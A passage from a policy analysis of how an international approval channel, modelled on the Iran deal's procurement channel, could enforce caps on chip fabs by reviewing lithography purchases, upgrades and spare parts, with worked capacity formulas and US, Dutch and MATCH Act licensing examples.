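The institute's complaint that agencies had only a few days with each proposal looks worse given these figures. The channel was receiving less than one proposal a month on average when officials described that pressure, so volume cannot have been the cause. More likely, the problem was that several agencies in each capital had to see every proposal within the same few weeks. A channel for chip equipment would have the same problem. The institute wanted the Joint Commission to lengthen the review by several weeks, which would have helped the investigators but pushed the average review time towards three months.

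The institute's other main criticism was of Russia. Officials from the six powers told the institute that Russia had exploited unclear rules from the start, sometimes with Chinese support, and one accused Russia of trying to manipulate the whole process. Western governments wanted states to enter each proposal in an online form, but Russia objected, so states kept emailing scanned documents that somebody had to retype. The institute expected this to cause mistakes and delays if the caseload grew.

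The account is one-sided, since it relies on unnamed officials and does not give Russia's reasons. The harm it describes is also limited, because every participant had a veto and Russia could not push a sale through against an American or European objection. Russia could still slow the reviewers' work and leave them with poorer information, which matters most when a lack of response counts as approval.

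Council members could also obstruct updates to the control lists. The Council adopted new editions of both lists in August 2017. When newer editions came out in 2019, one member put a hold on the update, according to UN Security Council (2019), which does not name the member. The facilitator's report for December 2024 still cited the 2017 editions. A seven-year delay may not matter much for machine tools, but in chipmaking it would leave whole generations of equipment off the list.

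The participants valued the channel for building confidence. In December 2017 the facilitator took the continuing flow of proposals as a sign of "steady confidence" in it. Speakers in Vienna had said that year that it helped each side believe the other was keeping to the deal. The working group still called the channel a "transparency and confidence-building instrument" in its reports in 2025, after four years without a new proposal. By then the confidence cannot have come from examining sales. Some of it might have come from the regular meetings, which kept Iranian, European, Russian and Chinese officials talking after most of the deal had broken down. However, diplomats tend to praise forums they depend on, and the channel did not stop Iran from abandoning its nuclear limits.

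The institute judged the channel by whether it would catch a bad purchase, while the participants judged it by whether it helped hold the agreement together. The UN's totals cannot show whether the channel would catch a bad purchase, because they do not cover what happened to the goods from the 37 approved sales after delivery.

### From 52 cases to thousands

Some of the channel's achievements do not depend on how many proposals it handled. Rival governments agreed to 37 specific sales to named buyers and refused five, and Iran stayed in the working group after the refusals. A UN official told the Vienna panel that every proposal up to then had met its deadline. These are useful precedents for a US-China agreement, which would also need hostile governments to make routine decisions together.

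The channel's workload, measured as the average number of cases open at once, equals the rate at which cases arrive multiplied by the time each one takes. In its busiest half-year the channel received one proposal a fortnight and took about seven weeks over each, which gives three or four open cases. The UN Security Council's *Fifth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2018) lists three under review at the end of that period.

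ASML sold 327 lithography systems in 2025, more than six times the number of cases the channel handled in its lifetime. If each system needed its own 50-day review, about 45 cases would be open at any moment, not counting applications for etching machines or spare parts. The comparison is rough, because one proposal could cover several items and a cap might not apply to every fab that buys from ASML. But the channel would still have to handle far more work than it ever did, and its history doesn't show whether it could.

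The facilitator's correspondence gives a rough idea of the paperwork each case required. In the first half of 2018, the facilitator sent 81 official communications and received 67. In the second half of 2023, when there were no proposals, it sent four and received six. Some of the 2018 letters concerned missiles and other matters, and the Council also received a dozen notices of exempt activities in that period. Even so, each case probably took between five and ten formal messages, not counting those between agencies in each capital.

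There were also too few cases to show much about accuracy. If the 42 decisions were a random sample, five refusals would be consistent with a long-run refusal rate anywhere from about 5% to 25%. They were not random, because governments had already held back the sales they expected to be refused. Missed diversions are even harder to estimate. If one proposal in fifty had concealed a diversion, the working group would have reviewed about one such proposal in total, and whether it caught that one would not show how often it would catch others.

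## Deciding which tools and upgrades need approval

Governments already have control lists for chipmaking equipment, just as they had nuclear lists before the Iran deal. But the chip lists classify machines by how fine a chip they can make, whereas a cap limits how many wafers a fab processes. The designers of a channel for capped fabs would therefore have to work out which purchases would let a fab exceed its cap.

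### From a cap on wafers to a list of purchases

For a fab's lithography machines, the calculation is short:

wafers per month = tools × wafers per hour × hours in the month × share of time in production ÷ exposures per wafer

The last term matters because a wafer needs at least one exposure for each layer of the chip, and sometimes several for a very fine layer. Purchases fall into three kinds, depending on which term they change.

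| Purchase | Term it changes | Suitable treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new, used or relocated machine | Number of tools | Approval for each machine |
| An upgrade, such as a stronger light source or a software option | Wafers per hour | Approval, with the added speed counted against the cap |
| Spare parts and repairs | Share of time in production | A faster route, because a refusal could stop the fab |

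Repairs can also raise output. If better maintenance lifts a machine's time in production from 80% to 90%, the fab makes an eighth more wafers. The simplest answer is to assume a high percentage when setting the cap, so that nobody has to argue over whether a repair raised output too much.

This example uses ASML's main EUV model, the NXE:3800E. It is specified at 220 wafers an hour, and ASML (2026) told investors in April that an upgrade to 230 was immediately available to every customer. ASML also said that its newer "high-NA" machines, which print finer detail, were available for use over 80% of the time. The NXE:3800E is a more mature design and probably does better, so 80% is a conservative figure for it. Chipmakers don't publish how many EUV exposures their processes need, but outside estimates for 3-nanometre processes are roughly 20 to 25. The example assumes 20.

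230 × 730 × 0.8 ÷ 20 ≈ 6,700 wafers a month

Ten such machines could support about 67,000 wafers a month, but this figure depends on the assumptions. If each wafer needs 25 exposures, each machine supports only about 5,400 wafers a month. If instead each machine spends 90% of its time in production, it supports about 7,600. The rated speed also assumes a standard dose of light, so a photoresist that needs more light slows the machine down. An approving body would have to adjust the formula for each fab using that fab's production records.

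The number of exposures is the hardest term to control, because a fab can change it without buying anything. If its engineers cut the exposures from 20 to 18, the same machines can process 11% more wafers. Changing to an older process could have a bigger effect. Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings* reports that ASML expects the number of EUV layers to rise again in coming generations of logic chips. A fab might get machines approved for a process with 30 exposures, then use them for one with 20 and process 50% more wafers. The approving body should therefore calculate capacity for the process with the fewest exposures that still makes worthwhile AI chips, even if the fab says it will run a newer one.

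ASML says customers have shown cases in which one high-NA exposure replaces three or four ordinary EUV exposures. The production model handles 175 wafers an hour, so on those layers it does the work of 525 to 700 ordinary exposures an hour, as much as two or three current EUV machines. Counting it as one machine in an approval would therefore allow far too much capacity.

### Upgrades add wafers without adding machines

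Suppose a capped fab has ten EUV machines, each running at 220 wafers an hour, which on the same assumptions gives it about 64,200 wafers a month. If it buys the upgrade to 230 for all ten, its capacity rises by about 2,900 wafers a month, a little less than half of what a new machine would add. If only new machines needed approval, the fab and ASML wouldn't have to tell anyone else about the upgrade.

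Larger upgrades are on the way. Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026) describes a 1,000-watt light source, up from 600, that ASML expects will let customers process about 330 wafers an hour by 2030. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, gives a longer-term projection of 400 to 500 wafers an hour. Some of these gains will come only with new models, such as one rated at 260 wafers an hour that ASML plans to start shipping in 2027. But if the example fab could upgrade its ten machines from 230 to 330 wafers an hour, it would gain about 29,000 wafers a month, equivalent to adding more than four machines.

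Fabs already buy a lot of upgrades. In 2025 ASML upgraded so many NXE:3800E machines that a substantial part of its EUV revenue moved from new systems to its service line. That line brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, €400 million more than the company had forecast, mainly because of upgrades. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in a results interview that upgrades give customers "pretty fast incremental capacity" within the space they already have (*Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). A channel that restricted new machines but not upgrades would make upgrades even more attractive.

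Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, notes that the extra speed is useful only if the steps before and after lithography keep pace. The formula's result should therefore be read as a ceiling on output. This limit doesn't justify exempting upgrades, because a fab can buy the other equipment later.

One workable rule would cap each fab's total wafers per hour instead of its number of machines. The ten machines at 220 wafers an hour would use 2,200 of the cap, and the upgrade would need another 100. If that exceeded the cap, the fab could retire a machine or go without the upgrade. The cap would also account for differences between new machines. MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reports that perhaps 20% of ASML's EUV shipments in 2026 would be an older model, which is rated at 160 wafers an hour.

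The approving body would need to know what an upgrade consists of. For the NXE:3800E, ASML lists a stronger light source, a new wafer handler, faster wafer stages and new imaging controls. Customs officers can look for the hardware, but a software option may be delivered without a physical shipment, so the duty to seek approval has to fall on the toolmaker.

### How many machines there would be to review

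ASML's plans give a good idea of the workload. In July, ASML (2026) set out its 2026 capacity and the increases it was planning or studying for the next two years.

| Machines a year | 2026 | 2027 (planned) | 2028 (under study) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV, excluding high-NA | 65 | about 85 | about 110 |
| DUV immersion | 130 | about 170 | about 220 |

Immersion machines are the most advanced DUV type, and they sharpen the image with a film of water between lens and wafer.

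In 2026 the two types together come to fewer than four machines a week. If each machine had its own 50-day review, as in the Iran channel, about 27 cases would be open at any time, or about 45 on the 2028 figures. A modest permanent staff could manage that. One application could also cover several identical machines for the same fab.

Lithography machines are expensive enough to make a careful review affordable. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts EUV system sales in 2025 at €11.6 billion, or about €240 million for each of the 48 machines. A review that cost €100,000 would add less than 0.05% to that price. The 279 DUV machines sold that year averaged about €43 million, based on ASML's system sales less EUV, metrology and inspection. Immersion machines cost more than this average, which includes much simpler types.

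The wait for EUV machines also leaves plenty of time for a review of seven or eight weeks. In July 2026 ASML had orders for nearly all the EUV machines it could build in 2027, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's investor call. A customer ordering then would probably have waited until 2028, and some now want to order for 2029 and 2030. An approval could be out of date by delivery, so the channel should approve the order early and check again shortly before the machine ships.

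EUV machines have few buyers. heise online's *Lithography systems* names TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron among ASML's customers, and these five do nearly all the world's EUV production. DUV buyers and suppliers are more scattered. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* reports that China alone took 33% of ASML's machines by number in 2025, down from 41% in 2024. SemiWiki lists Nikon of Japan and SMEE of China as competing suppliers of DUV machines.

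Approving each machine individually is therefore practical for EUV and probably for immersion DUV. It would be wasteful for the simpler DUV machines, which print undemanding layers and supply ordinary industries, unless they were going to a capped fab.

### Used, relocated and replacement machines

ASML estimates that about 95% of the lithography systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and that many customers sell the ones they no longer need. ASML itself sold 38 used systems in 2024, 27 in 2025 and 17 in the first half of 2026 (ASML, 2026). These figures exclude direct sales between chipmakers. The approval requirement should follow each machine by serial number through every change of owner, and ASML could report when a machine it services has a new owner.

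Moving a machine between two fabs of the same company involves no sale, so a review of sales alone would miss it. The Iran channel's end-use certificate dealt with a similar problem by restricting transfers between users, but for chips the certificate would have to name the building as well as the user. Otherwise a company could install machines in an uncapped plant and later move them to a capped one. Moving an EUV scanner takes a long time and normally requires the manufacturer's engineers, so the approving body would have a good chance of learning about it.

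Replacements need the same calculation as upgrades. A fab that swaps ten worn-out machines rated at 160 wafers an hour for ten rated at 230 increases its lithography capacity by 44%. Seven of the new machines would keep capacity about the same. Buyers elsewhere will often want the old machines, and a fab that kept them in a warehouse could bring them back into use if its government left the agreement. An approval for a replacement should therefore state what happens to the old machine and take effect only when somebody has confirmed that it has left the production line.

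### Can DUV machines do the work of EUV?

Chipmakers managed without EUV for years, which is an objection to concentrating on it. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process, in 2018, used only DUV, and China's SMIC later made 7-nanometre chips without any EUV machines. Both used multiple patterning, which splits a pattern too fine for one DUV exposure into several coarser ones. EUV can replace these exposures with a single one, but a fab short of EUV machines could use several DUV exposures instead.

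The formula gives a rough estimate of how many immersion machines it takes to replace one EUV machine. From 2027, ASML's main immersion models will handle 330 wafers an hour. If each EUV exposure takes three immersion exposures to replace, replacing an EUV machine that handles 230 wafers an hour takes about 2.1 immersion machines. With four exposures, it takes 2.8. On those numbers, the 130 immersion machines that ASML ships in a year could replace the output of roughly 45 to 60 EUV machines.

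In practice, they would replace less. Each extra exposure has to line up with the others, so errors build up and more chips fail. The method also takes more etching and deposition between exposures, and it may not be economic for the finest layers of the newest processes. But a government that had left the agreement might accept high costs and many failed chips. The objection is strong enough that immersion machines belong on the approval list, at least when the buyer is a capped fab or could become a rival to one.

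A fab preparing to switch to DUV would have to order far more etching and deposition equipment than its declared process required, and the orders would be visible early. In general, a fab's output is limited by the type of machine with the least capacity. Limiting EUV scanners limits output as long as they are the bottleneck, but a fab could build up all its other equipment in advance and then need only a few more scanners to multiply its output after leaving the agreement. Etching and deposition machines are too numerous to review in the same way as scanners. Toolmakers could instead report their deliveries to capped fabs, and the approving body could step in when a fab's stock of one type outgrew the rest.

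Inspection machines present the same problem because so many are sold. ASML sold about 200 metrology and inspection systems in 2025, and KLA is a larger supplier in that market. But these machines can be a bottleneck. ASML's newest measuring machine works 60% faster than its predecessor, and the company's chief executive said that without such gains, measurement would start to limit customers' capacity as well.

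Mask making is easier to watch because only a few firms, chiefly IMS Nanofabrication in Austria and NuFlare in Japan, make the electron-beam machines that write advanced masks. Every chip design needs its own set of photomasks, the patterned plates used in lithography, so masks determine which chips a fab can make. They have little effect on how many wafers it can process.

### What existing control lists measure

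The nuclear dual-use list and today's chip equipment lists work in much the same way. Each entry names a type of item and sets a technical threshold above which an exporter needs a licence.

| Item | List | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lathe | Nuclear dual-use | Positions its cutting tool to within 6 micrometres |
| Frequency changer | Nuclear dual-use | Runs at 600 hertz or more, with tight control of the frequency |
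| EUV scanner | US | Uses light of a wavelength below 193 nanometres |
| Immersion DUV scanner | US | Resolves features of 45 nanometres or less and aligns layers to within 2.4 nanometres |

The Dutch controls of 2023 at first covered only immersion machines that aligned layers to within 1.5 nanometres. In 2024 the government extended them to two older models. Japan added 23 kinds of equipment to its list in 2023, including machines for etching, deposition and cleaning. The Netherlands added certain metrology and inspection systems in January 2025, and that November the EU added some of the Dutch controls, including those on immersion machines, to its common list.

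All these thresholds concern what a machine can make. That suited the nuclear list, where the question was whether a lathe was accurate enough to make centrifuge parts, and even a few such lathes could matter. It also suits export controls meant to keep a country from reaching the leading edge. But a capped fab is already there, and the concern is how much it makes. None of the lithography entries sets a limit on wafers per hour, so an upgrade that makes a machine 40% faster doesn't change how the list classifies it.

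A cap would need entries with speed thresholds, such as one covering any change that raises a listed machine's rated throughput by more than 2%. The threshold has to be low because the upgrade from 220 to 230 adds only 4.5%. It should also apply to the total increase over a year or more, or a supplier could split the same upgrade into smaller ones that each stay under the threshold.

One part of the US rules comes closer to what a cap requires because it controls items by destination. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences for almost any American item destined for a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, whether or not the item is on a list. An agreement could similarly name the capped fabs and require approval or notice for any production machine that enters them. This would reduce the harm from outdated lists, a problem in the Iran channel.

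### The same scanner prints AI chips and phone chips

Even a perfect list of tools would cap only the total number of wafers, because the same tools make AI chips and other chips. In July, ASML said its customers were expanding 3-nanometre production for AI accelerators, and that the 2-nanometre process would serve both high-performance computing and phones. EUV machines also print both ordinary DRAM and high-bandwidth memory.

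Suppose the example fab, with its ten machines and 67,000 wafers a month, uses a fifth of its wafers for AI processors. A wafer holds about 60 chips of the largest size a scanner can print, so the fab starts about 800,000 AI chips a month, before rejects. If it used every wafer for AI processors, it would start about 4 million. This fivefold increase would require no new machines or upgrades, so a channel that approved only equipment would have nothing to review.

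The switch could also be quick. According to ASML, turning a wafer into finished chips takes up to six months. A fab that already had the masks could deliver its first extra AI chips within about half a year, whereas a new EUV machine ordered today might not arrive for more than a year. Controlling tools is a good way to prevent gradual growth in capacity, but a government planning to break out would get extra AI chips faster by switching over production lines that make phone chips.

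A strict cap on total wafers might not restrain AI chips even while the agreement held. Chipmakers already cannot meet demand, and ASML says the shortage affects phones and PCs as well as AI. Under a cap, the wafers would go to the customers who paid most. At present those are likely to be AI companies, in which case the cap would mostly reduce chip production for phones.

Several additions could close the gap, at different costs:

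- The agreement could set a separate limit on AI wafers, with a count of wafers by design inside the fab. This is the most direct answer, and it fits the fab inspections that Barnett and colleagues propose.
- Mask makers could register each set of masks for a capped fab. A fab with no masks for an AI chip cannot print one, and preparing a new set takes time. The approving body would need experts able to tell an AI design from a phone design, and chipmakers guard their designs closely.
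- The limits could extend to high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which AI accelerators need and phone processors mostly do without. But a country might redesign its chips to use ordinary memory and accept slower ones.

All three depend on a definition of an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that US export controls already distinguish AI chips from other chips, and they expect a verification scheme to do the same. The MIRI draft treaty sets its limits in "H100-equivalents", which measure a chip's computing power against that of Nvidia's H100. The unit suits data centres but is awkward for fabs, since a better design gets more computing power from the same wafer. A cap counted in wafers would have to fall over time to hold computing power steady, and a cap in H100-equivalents would require someone to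 rate every new design.

The agreement should rely mainly on the count of AI wafers, with the limit on tools as a backstop. The tool limit determines how many AI chips a fab could make if it stopped honouring the count, so negotiators should set it by assuming that every advanced wafer the fab can process could be used for AI chips.

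## Approving spare parts and service without stopping the fab

Parts and service need a faster approval procedure than new machines, because a delayed part can stop an already approved scanner. The procedure must still prevent a fab from using "repairs" to add capacity or keep an unapproved machine running.

### How a scanner stays in production

An EUV scanner makes its light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, and the droplet generator wears out, so engineers replace both on a schedule. The lasers and optics in DUV machines also age fairly predictably. Pumps, power supplies, sensors and motors are more likely to fail without warning.

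The toolmaker's engineers, often based at or beside the fab, do much of this work with the fab's own technicians. If they can't find a fault, specialists elsewhere may examine the machine's data. Common parts sit in a local store, while expensive modules may have to come from a regional warehouse or the toolmaker's factory. The toolmaker also sends software updates, which mostly correct faults but sometimes make the machine faster.

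A bill now before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment in China, and it has an unusually full definition of servicing. One version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), covers work done in person or remotely and puts all of it under one licence requirement. A cap would have to treat the activities differently:

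| Activity in the bill's definition | What it does for a capped fab |
| --- | --- |
| Repair, testing, diagnosis, troubleshooting | Returns a machine to its earlier output |
| Calibration, overhaul, refurbishment | Mostly restores output, but may keep the machine running for more of the month |
| Software updates, customisation, process adjustments | May raise output without any new hardware |
| Installation | Adds capacity if the machine is new or comes from another site |
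| Training, transfer of maintenance know-how | Makes the fab less dependent on the toolmaker |

ASML's service revenue of €8.2 billion in 2025 includes upgrades, so the cost of maintenance alone is unclear. The company's yearly sales since the mid-1990s, and its estimate that 95% of those machines are still in use, suggest that roughly 6,000 are installed. Service revenue therefore averaged about €1.4 million per machine in 2025, although a new EUV scanner must cost far more to maintain than a 20-year-old DUV machine.

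Uptime figures also vary with the type of machine and the definition. ASML's figure of over 80% is for its newest high-NA scanners, while mature DUV machines usually exceed 90%. Some figures count only the hours when a machine was ready to work, and others exclude planned maintenance. An approving body should choose one definition before using uptime to calculate a fab's capacity.

### What a 50-day wait would do to output

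Suppose a machine breaks down and needs a part that the local store doesn't have. Ignoring planned maintenance, the share of time it can run is:

days between such failures ÷ (days between failures + days waiting for the part)

Toolmakers don't publish how often this happens, so the intervals below are illustrative. The 50-day wait is the average review time in the Iran channel.

| Running time between failures | Part arrives in 2 days | Part arrives in 50 days |
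| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 98% | 65% |
| 6 months | 99% | 78% |
| 12 months | 99% | 88% |

With a failure every three months, the fab would lose about a third of its lithography capacity waiting for the review. The review would in effect set a tighter cap than the one the governments negotiated.

A slow procedure is bad for security as well as for production. The fab would respond by keeping more spares, which would solve its immediate problem but give every fab a legitimate reason to build up a large parts store. A government preparing to leave the agreement would want the same store.

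### American licences for foreign-owned fabs in China

The United States has spent four years trying to keep some fabs in China running without letting them grow. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips there, and Taiwan's TSMC makes logic chips. When Washington restricted chip equipment for China in October 2022, it gave these companies temporary exemptions, which it later replaced with a more lasting one called validated end-user status. Tom's Hardware's *US grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments* explains that this status let approved factories receive controlled American tools without a separate licence for each shipment.

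In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the status from the Korean firms' fabs, and it soon did the same for TSMC. The change took effect on 31 December. The department said it would license supplies for running the existing fabs but not for expanding their capacity or upgrading their technology. It estimated that the first withdrawal alone would bring about 1,000 extra licence applications a year, whereas the Iran channel handled 52 proposals in total.

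Asia News Network's *South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout* describes industry fears that the new rules would delay even routine purchases. It quotes an industry source who said that new equipment takes months to stabilise and that uncertain approvals would complicate production planning. SK Hynix had a lot at stake because its Wuxi plant made about 40% of its DRAM.

Washington then chose annual licences, a middle course between the old status and a licence for every shipment. Samsung and SK Hynix received licences to bring chipmaking equipment into China throughout 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025) adds that the companies must reapply every year from 2027. TSMC also received an annual licence for its Nanjing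 fab and said its suppliers would not need individual ones.

This is close to a standing approval, one permission covering many shipments to a named site for a set period. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that American officials had proposed a "site licence" under which the Korean firms would request exact quantities of restricted equipment, parts and materials for a year. The companies haven't published their final licences, so it is unclear whether that condition survived. Exact quantities would be hard to give for spare parts, because a fab can forecast how many mirrors will wear out but not which power supply will fail, or when.

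#### Maintenance, upgrades and expansion

IBS Electronics' *U.S. replaces open-ended China fab access with annual licenses* (2026), an article from a parts distributor, says the licences are meant to maintain current production, without expansion or major technology upgrades. In practice the limit on upgrades looks loose. Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (2026) reported in August that both firms were increasing spending on equipment for their existing Chinese flash-memory lines through 2027. Коммерсантъ's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026) reported that by October they were modernising their Chinese plants to make more advanced memory, and that Samsung said it was working closely with Washington.

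Some of the new equipment may not be American, and the reports don't list what Washington approved. But the firms could hardly have planned such work if the licences reliably blocked upgrades. The word "major" is vague, and replacing an old machine with a newer one is both maintenance and an upgrade.

Washington has been stricter about expansion. SK Hynix asked to install additional tools in an empty part of its fab in Dalian, known as Mod B. 이 (2026), in *美 상무부, SK하이닉스 中 다롄 공장 증설용 장비 허가 보류…뉴욕 투자에도 영향*, reported in November that the Commerce Department had neither approved nor formally refused the request. The difference probably arises because anyone can see whether a company has filled an empty hall with machines, whereas an official needs production records to tell whether a refitted line has become faster. A capped fab's standing approval should therefore state each machine's rated speed,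 so that any upgrade can be measured against it.

The Dalian case also became linked to another negotiation. Wang (2026), in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*, described how the missing approval put pressure on a planned factory complex in New York, which faced a year-end deadline for tax incentives. In early December SK Hynix's American subsidiary gave up its option on the land. Ma (2026), in *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan*, a Chinese state media article relaying Reuters, says the company had wanted income from an expanded Dalian plant to help finance the American one. Whatever Washington's reasons for the delay, a government can use pending requests as leverage if its licensing office can leave them unanswered.

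An unanswered request to renew a parts licence could stop an existing fab, whereas an unanswered request to expand would not. As of early December 2026, Washington does not appear to have announced its decision for 2027, and the current licences are due to expire at the end of the month. A channel for capped fabs should avoid leaving renewals this late. Its standing approvals could continue until the approving body votes to end them, or the body could decide on renewals at least six months before the approvals expire.

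### What happened when engineers left in 2022

The October 2022 rules also barred American citizens, permanent residents and companies from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. Within days, KLA and Lam Research withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese maker of flash memory. They paused support for machines already in the fab and stopped installing new ones for the time being. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. Samsung and SK Hynix received exemptions almost immediately, so suppliers could keep supporting their Chinese fabs.

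YMTC stayed in business. In late 2022, after Washington had also put the company on a trade blacklist, TrendForce forecast that it might leave the market for advanced flash memory as soon as 2024. But *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, still describes YMTC and CXMT as the two dominant Chinese memory makers.

This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. European and Japanese toolmakers could keep supporting YMTC with non-American staff, and Chinese toolmakers took over some of the work. YMTC doesn't publish its yields or machine uptime, so outsiders can't tell how much production it lost. CSIS also writes that both Chinese firms rely heavily on ASML equipment and that an abrupt end to ASML's tool sales or servicing would reduce their capacity.

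How long a scanner can run without its maker's support is uncertain. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that some ASML machines in China could become inoperable as soon as 2025 if the company stopped maintaining them. A fab might slow the decline if it could hire the toolmaker's former engineers, who would know how to fit a new laser module, but it would still have to obtain the module.

How long a lithography machine keeps running after service ends probably depends on which part fails first. A fab can rebuild a pump or buy one elsewhere, but it can't do either with a precision mirror from Zeiss. EUV machines are likely to fail sooner than DUV machines because they have more parts that only one company makes. Direct evidence is scarce because ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China and no fab is known to have run one for long without ASML's support. An agreement should therefore not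 rely on machines failing within a particular number of months.

### Dutch licences and the MATCH Act

ASML's machines also need Dutch permission. The Dutch controls of 2023 cover the listed immersion machines and their software and technology, so a software update or a technical document may need a licence. According to the same Bloomberg report, the Dutch government was likely to let some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts in China lapse at the end of 2024. Some of this work must have continued, because it was still the subject of a diplomatic dispute two years later.

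In January 2025 the Dutch government said it would leave most of ASML's sales to China out of its public reports on dual-use exports, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a typical servicing licence covers one machine or one customer, or how quickly officials approve an urgent part. An international body would need to get that information from the Dutch government before designing its own procedure, since the Netherlands has more experience of licensing lithography service than anyone else.

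The MATCH Act would put American rules on top of the Dutch ones. Its sponsors, in the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), said they wanted to close "servicing" loopholes in the present controls. In their view a ban on new machines does too little if foreign engineers keep the old ones in good condition. The bill's treatment of servicing has softened since the spring:

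| | As introduced, April 2026 | House substitute, April 2026 | Terms reported in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Servicing at the targeted Chinese fabs | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required | US permission required |
| Time for allies to adopt matching rules | 150 days, or up to 240 with a waiver | 240 days, or up to 300 with a waiver | 150 days |

The first column comes from the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), and the last from Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The substitute is ambiguous about how officials should judge servicing applications. Its main provisions require a licence for servicing but attach a presumption of denial only to exports. However, a later clause requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". If that means the standard for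 exports, companies could expect refusal for repairs too.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). In July senators put it in a package of amendments to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed it on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal writes that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. Supporters wanted a final vote before the holiday recess (葉, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, 2026). As of 5 December the MATCH Act was not law.

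The Dutch government objects most to the MATCH Act's reach beyond US borders. A foreign ministry spokesperson called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit, according to Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, while JPMorgan estimates a loss of 10% of the company's 2028 revenue.

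ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that limits on sales would push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his argument partly applies to a cap too. A fab that can't rely on its supplier for repairs will look for another, perhaps one outside the agreement. Reliable service gives it a reason to stay with suppliers that the approving body can monitor.

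Both House versions of the bill exempt existing Chinese fabs that remain foreign-owned. That makes sense if the concern is who owns the chips, but a capped fab could exceed its limit under any owner, so a channel would have to apply to named sites. The bill also puts foreign machines under American authority because they contain American technology. A toolmaker that serviced them in violation of the rules could face fines, seizure of assets or loss of American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. ASML could therefore have an international body's approval for a repair and still be unable to carry it out, the same problem that American sanctions caused for the Iran channel.

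### One permission per part, per site, or none

If every part needed its own approval, reviewers would have a complete record and could stop a suspicious order before it shipped. But they would have to review thousands of harmless orders for parts like seals and circuit boards, so they would probably stop reading closely and could miss a dangerous one. The delays would also be costly, as the 50-day example shows.

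The political risk may be greater than the administrative one. In the Iran channel, any participant could block a sale. If the same rule applied to spare parts, a government could shut down a rival's scanner by objecting to a single power supply, without having to accuse anyone of a violation. A chipmaker that foresaw this would resist joining, and its government would probably demand the right to hold large reserves of parts.

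Notification alone, which the Iran deal used for light-water reactors, avoids these problems. A fab's repairs would never wait for an official, but the approving body would learn about parts only after they had arrived, too late to stop them. If a company with 10 machines ordered enough light-source modules for 15, the body would have to persuade it to give the extra modules back.

A standing approval with a parts allowance suits the expensive parts better. The body would approve the site, its machines and its suppliers once. The suppliers could then ship parts at any time, up to a limit based on how many the approved machines need. An order above the limit would need a separate decision. The main weaknesses are that someone has to set the limit correctly and that a toolmaker might describe an upgrade as a repair.

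The best arrangement would combine the methods according to what each purchase can do:

| Purchase | Procedure |
| --- | --- |
| Seals, filters, cables and other parts with many makers | Quarterly notice |
| Light-source modules, optics, wafer stages and similar parts | Standing approval, counted against the allowance |
| Repairs, remote diagnosis and software that corrects faults | Standing approval, with a log of the work |
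| Any part or software that raises a machine's rated speed | Separate approval, as for other upgrades |

The House substitute offers a starting point for the second row. It directs officials to consider whether certain components are "chokepoints", items that China can't make in volume to the standard of the market leader. Its examples include electrostatic chucks (which hold the wafer flat), deep ultraviolet light sources, optics, lasers and some radio-frequency power generators. The list should stay short, because a common pump does little to increase a fab's capacity, and counting pumps would take time that inspectors could spend on mirrors.

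Permission for engineers should name the company and the site rather than each person. The 2022 rules restricted engineers by nationality, so a repair could depend on who was on shift.

### An allowance for ten machines

The earlier example fab had ten EUV scanners that spent 80% of the time in production. Suppose one of their modules lasts 5,000 running hours on average. A real allowance would replace this assumed figure with one from the toolmaker's records for each type of part.

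modules per year = machines × hours in the year × share of time in production ÷ hours each module lasts

10 × 8,760 × 0.8 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 14

The approving body might allow 14 modules a year plus a reserve of two, because some will fail early. For a part that fails about once in ten machine-years, the fab would get one a year and perhaps one in reserve.

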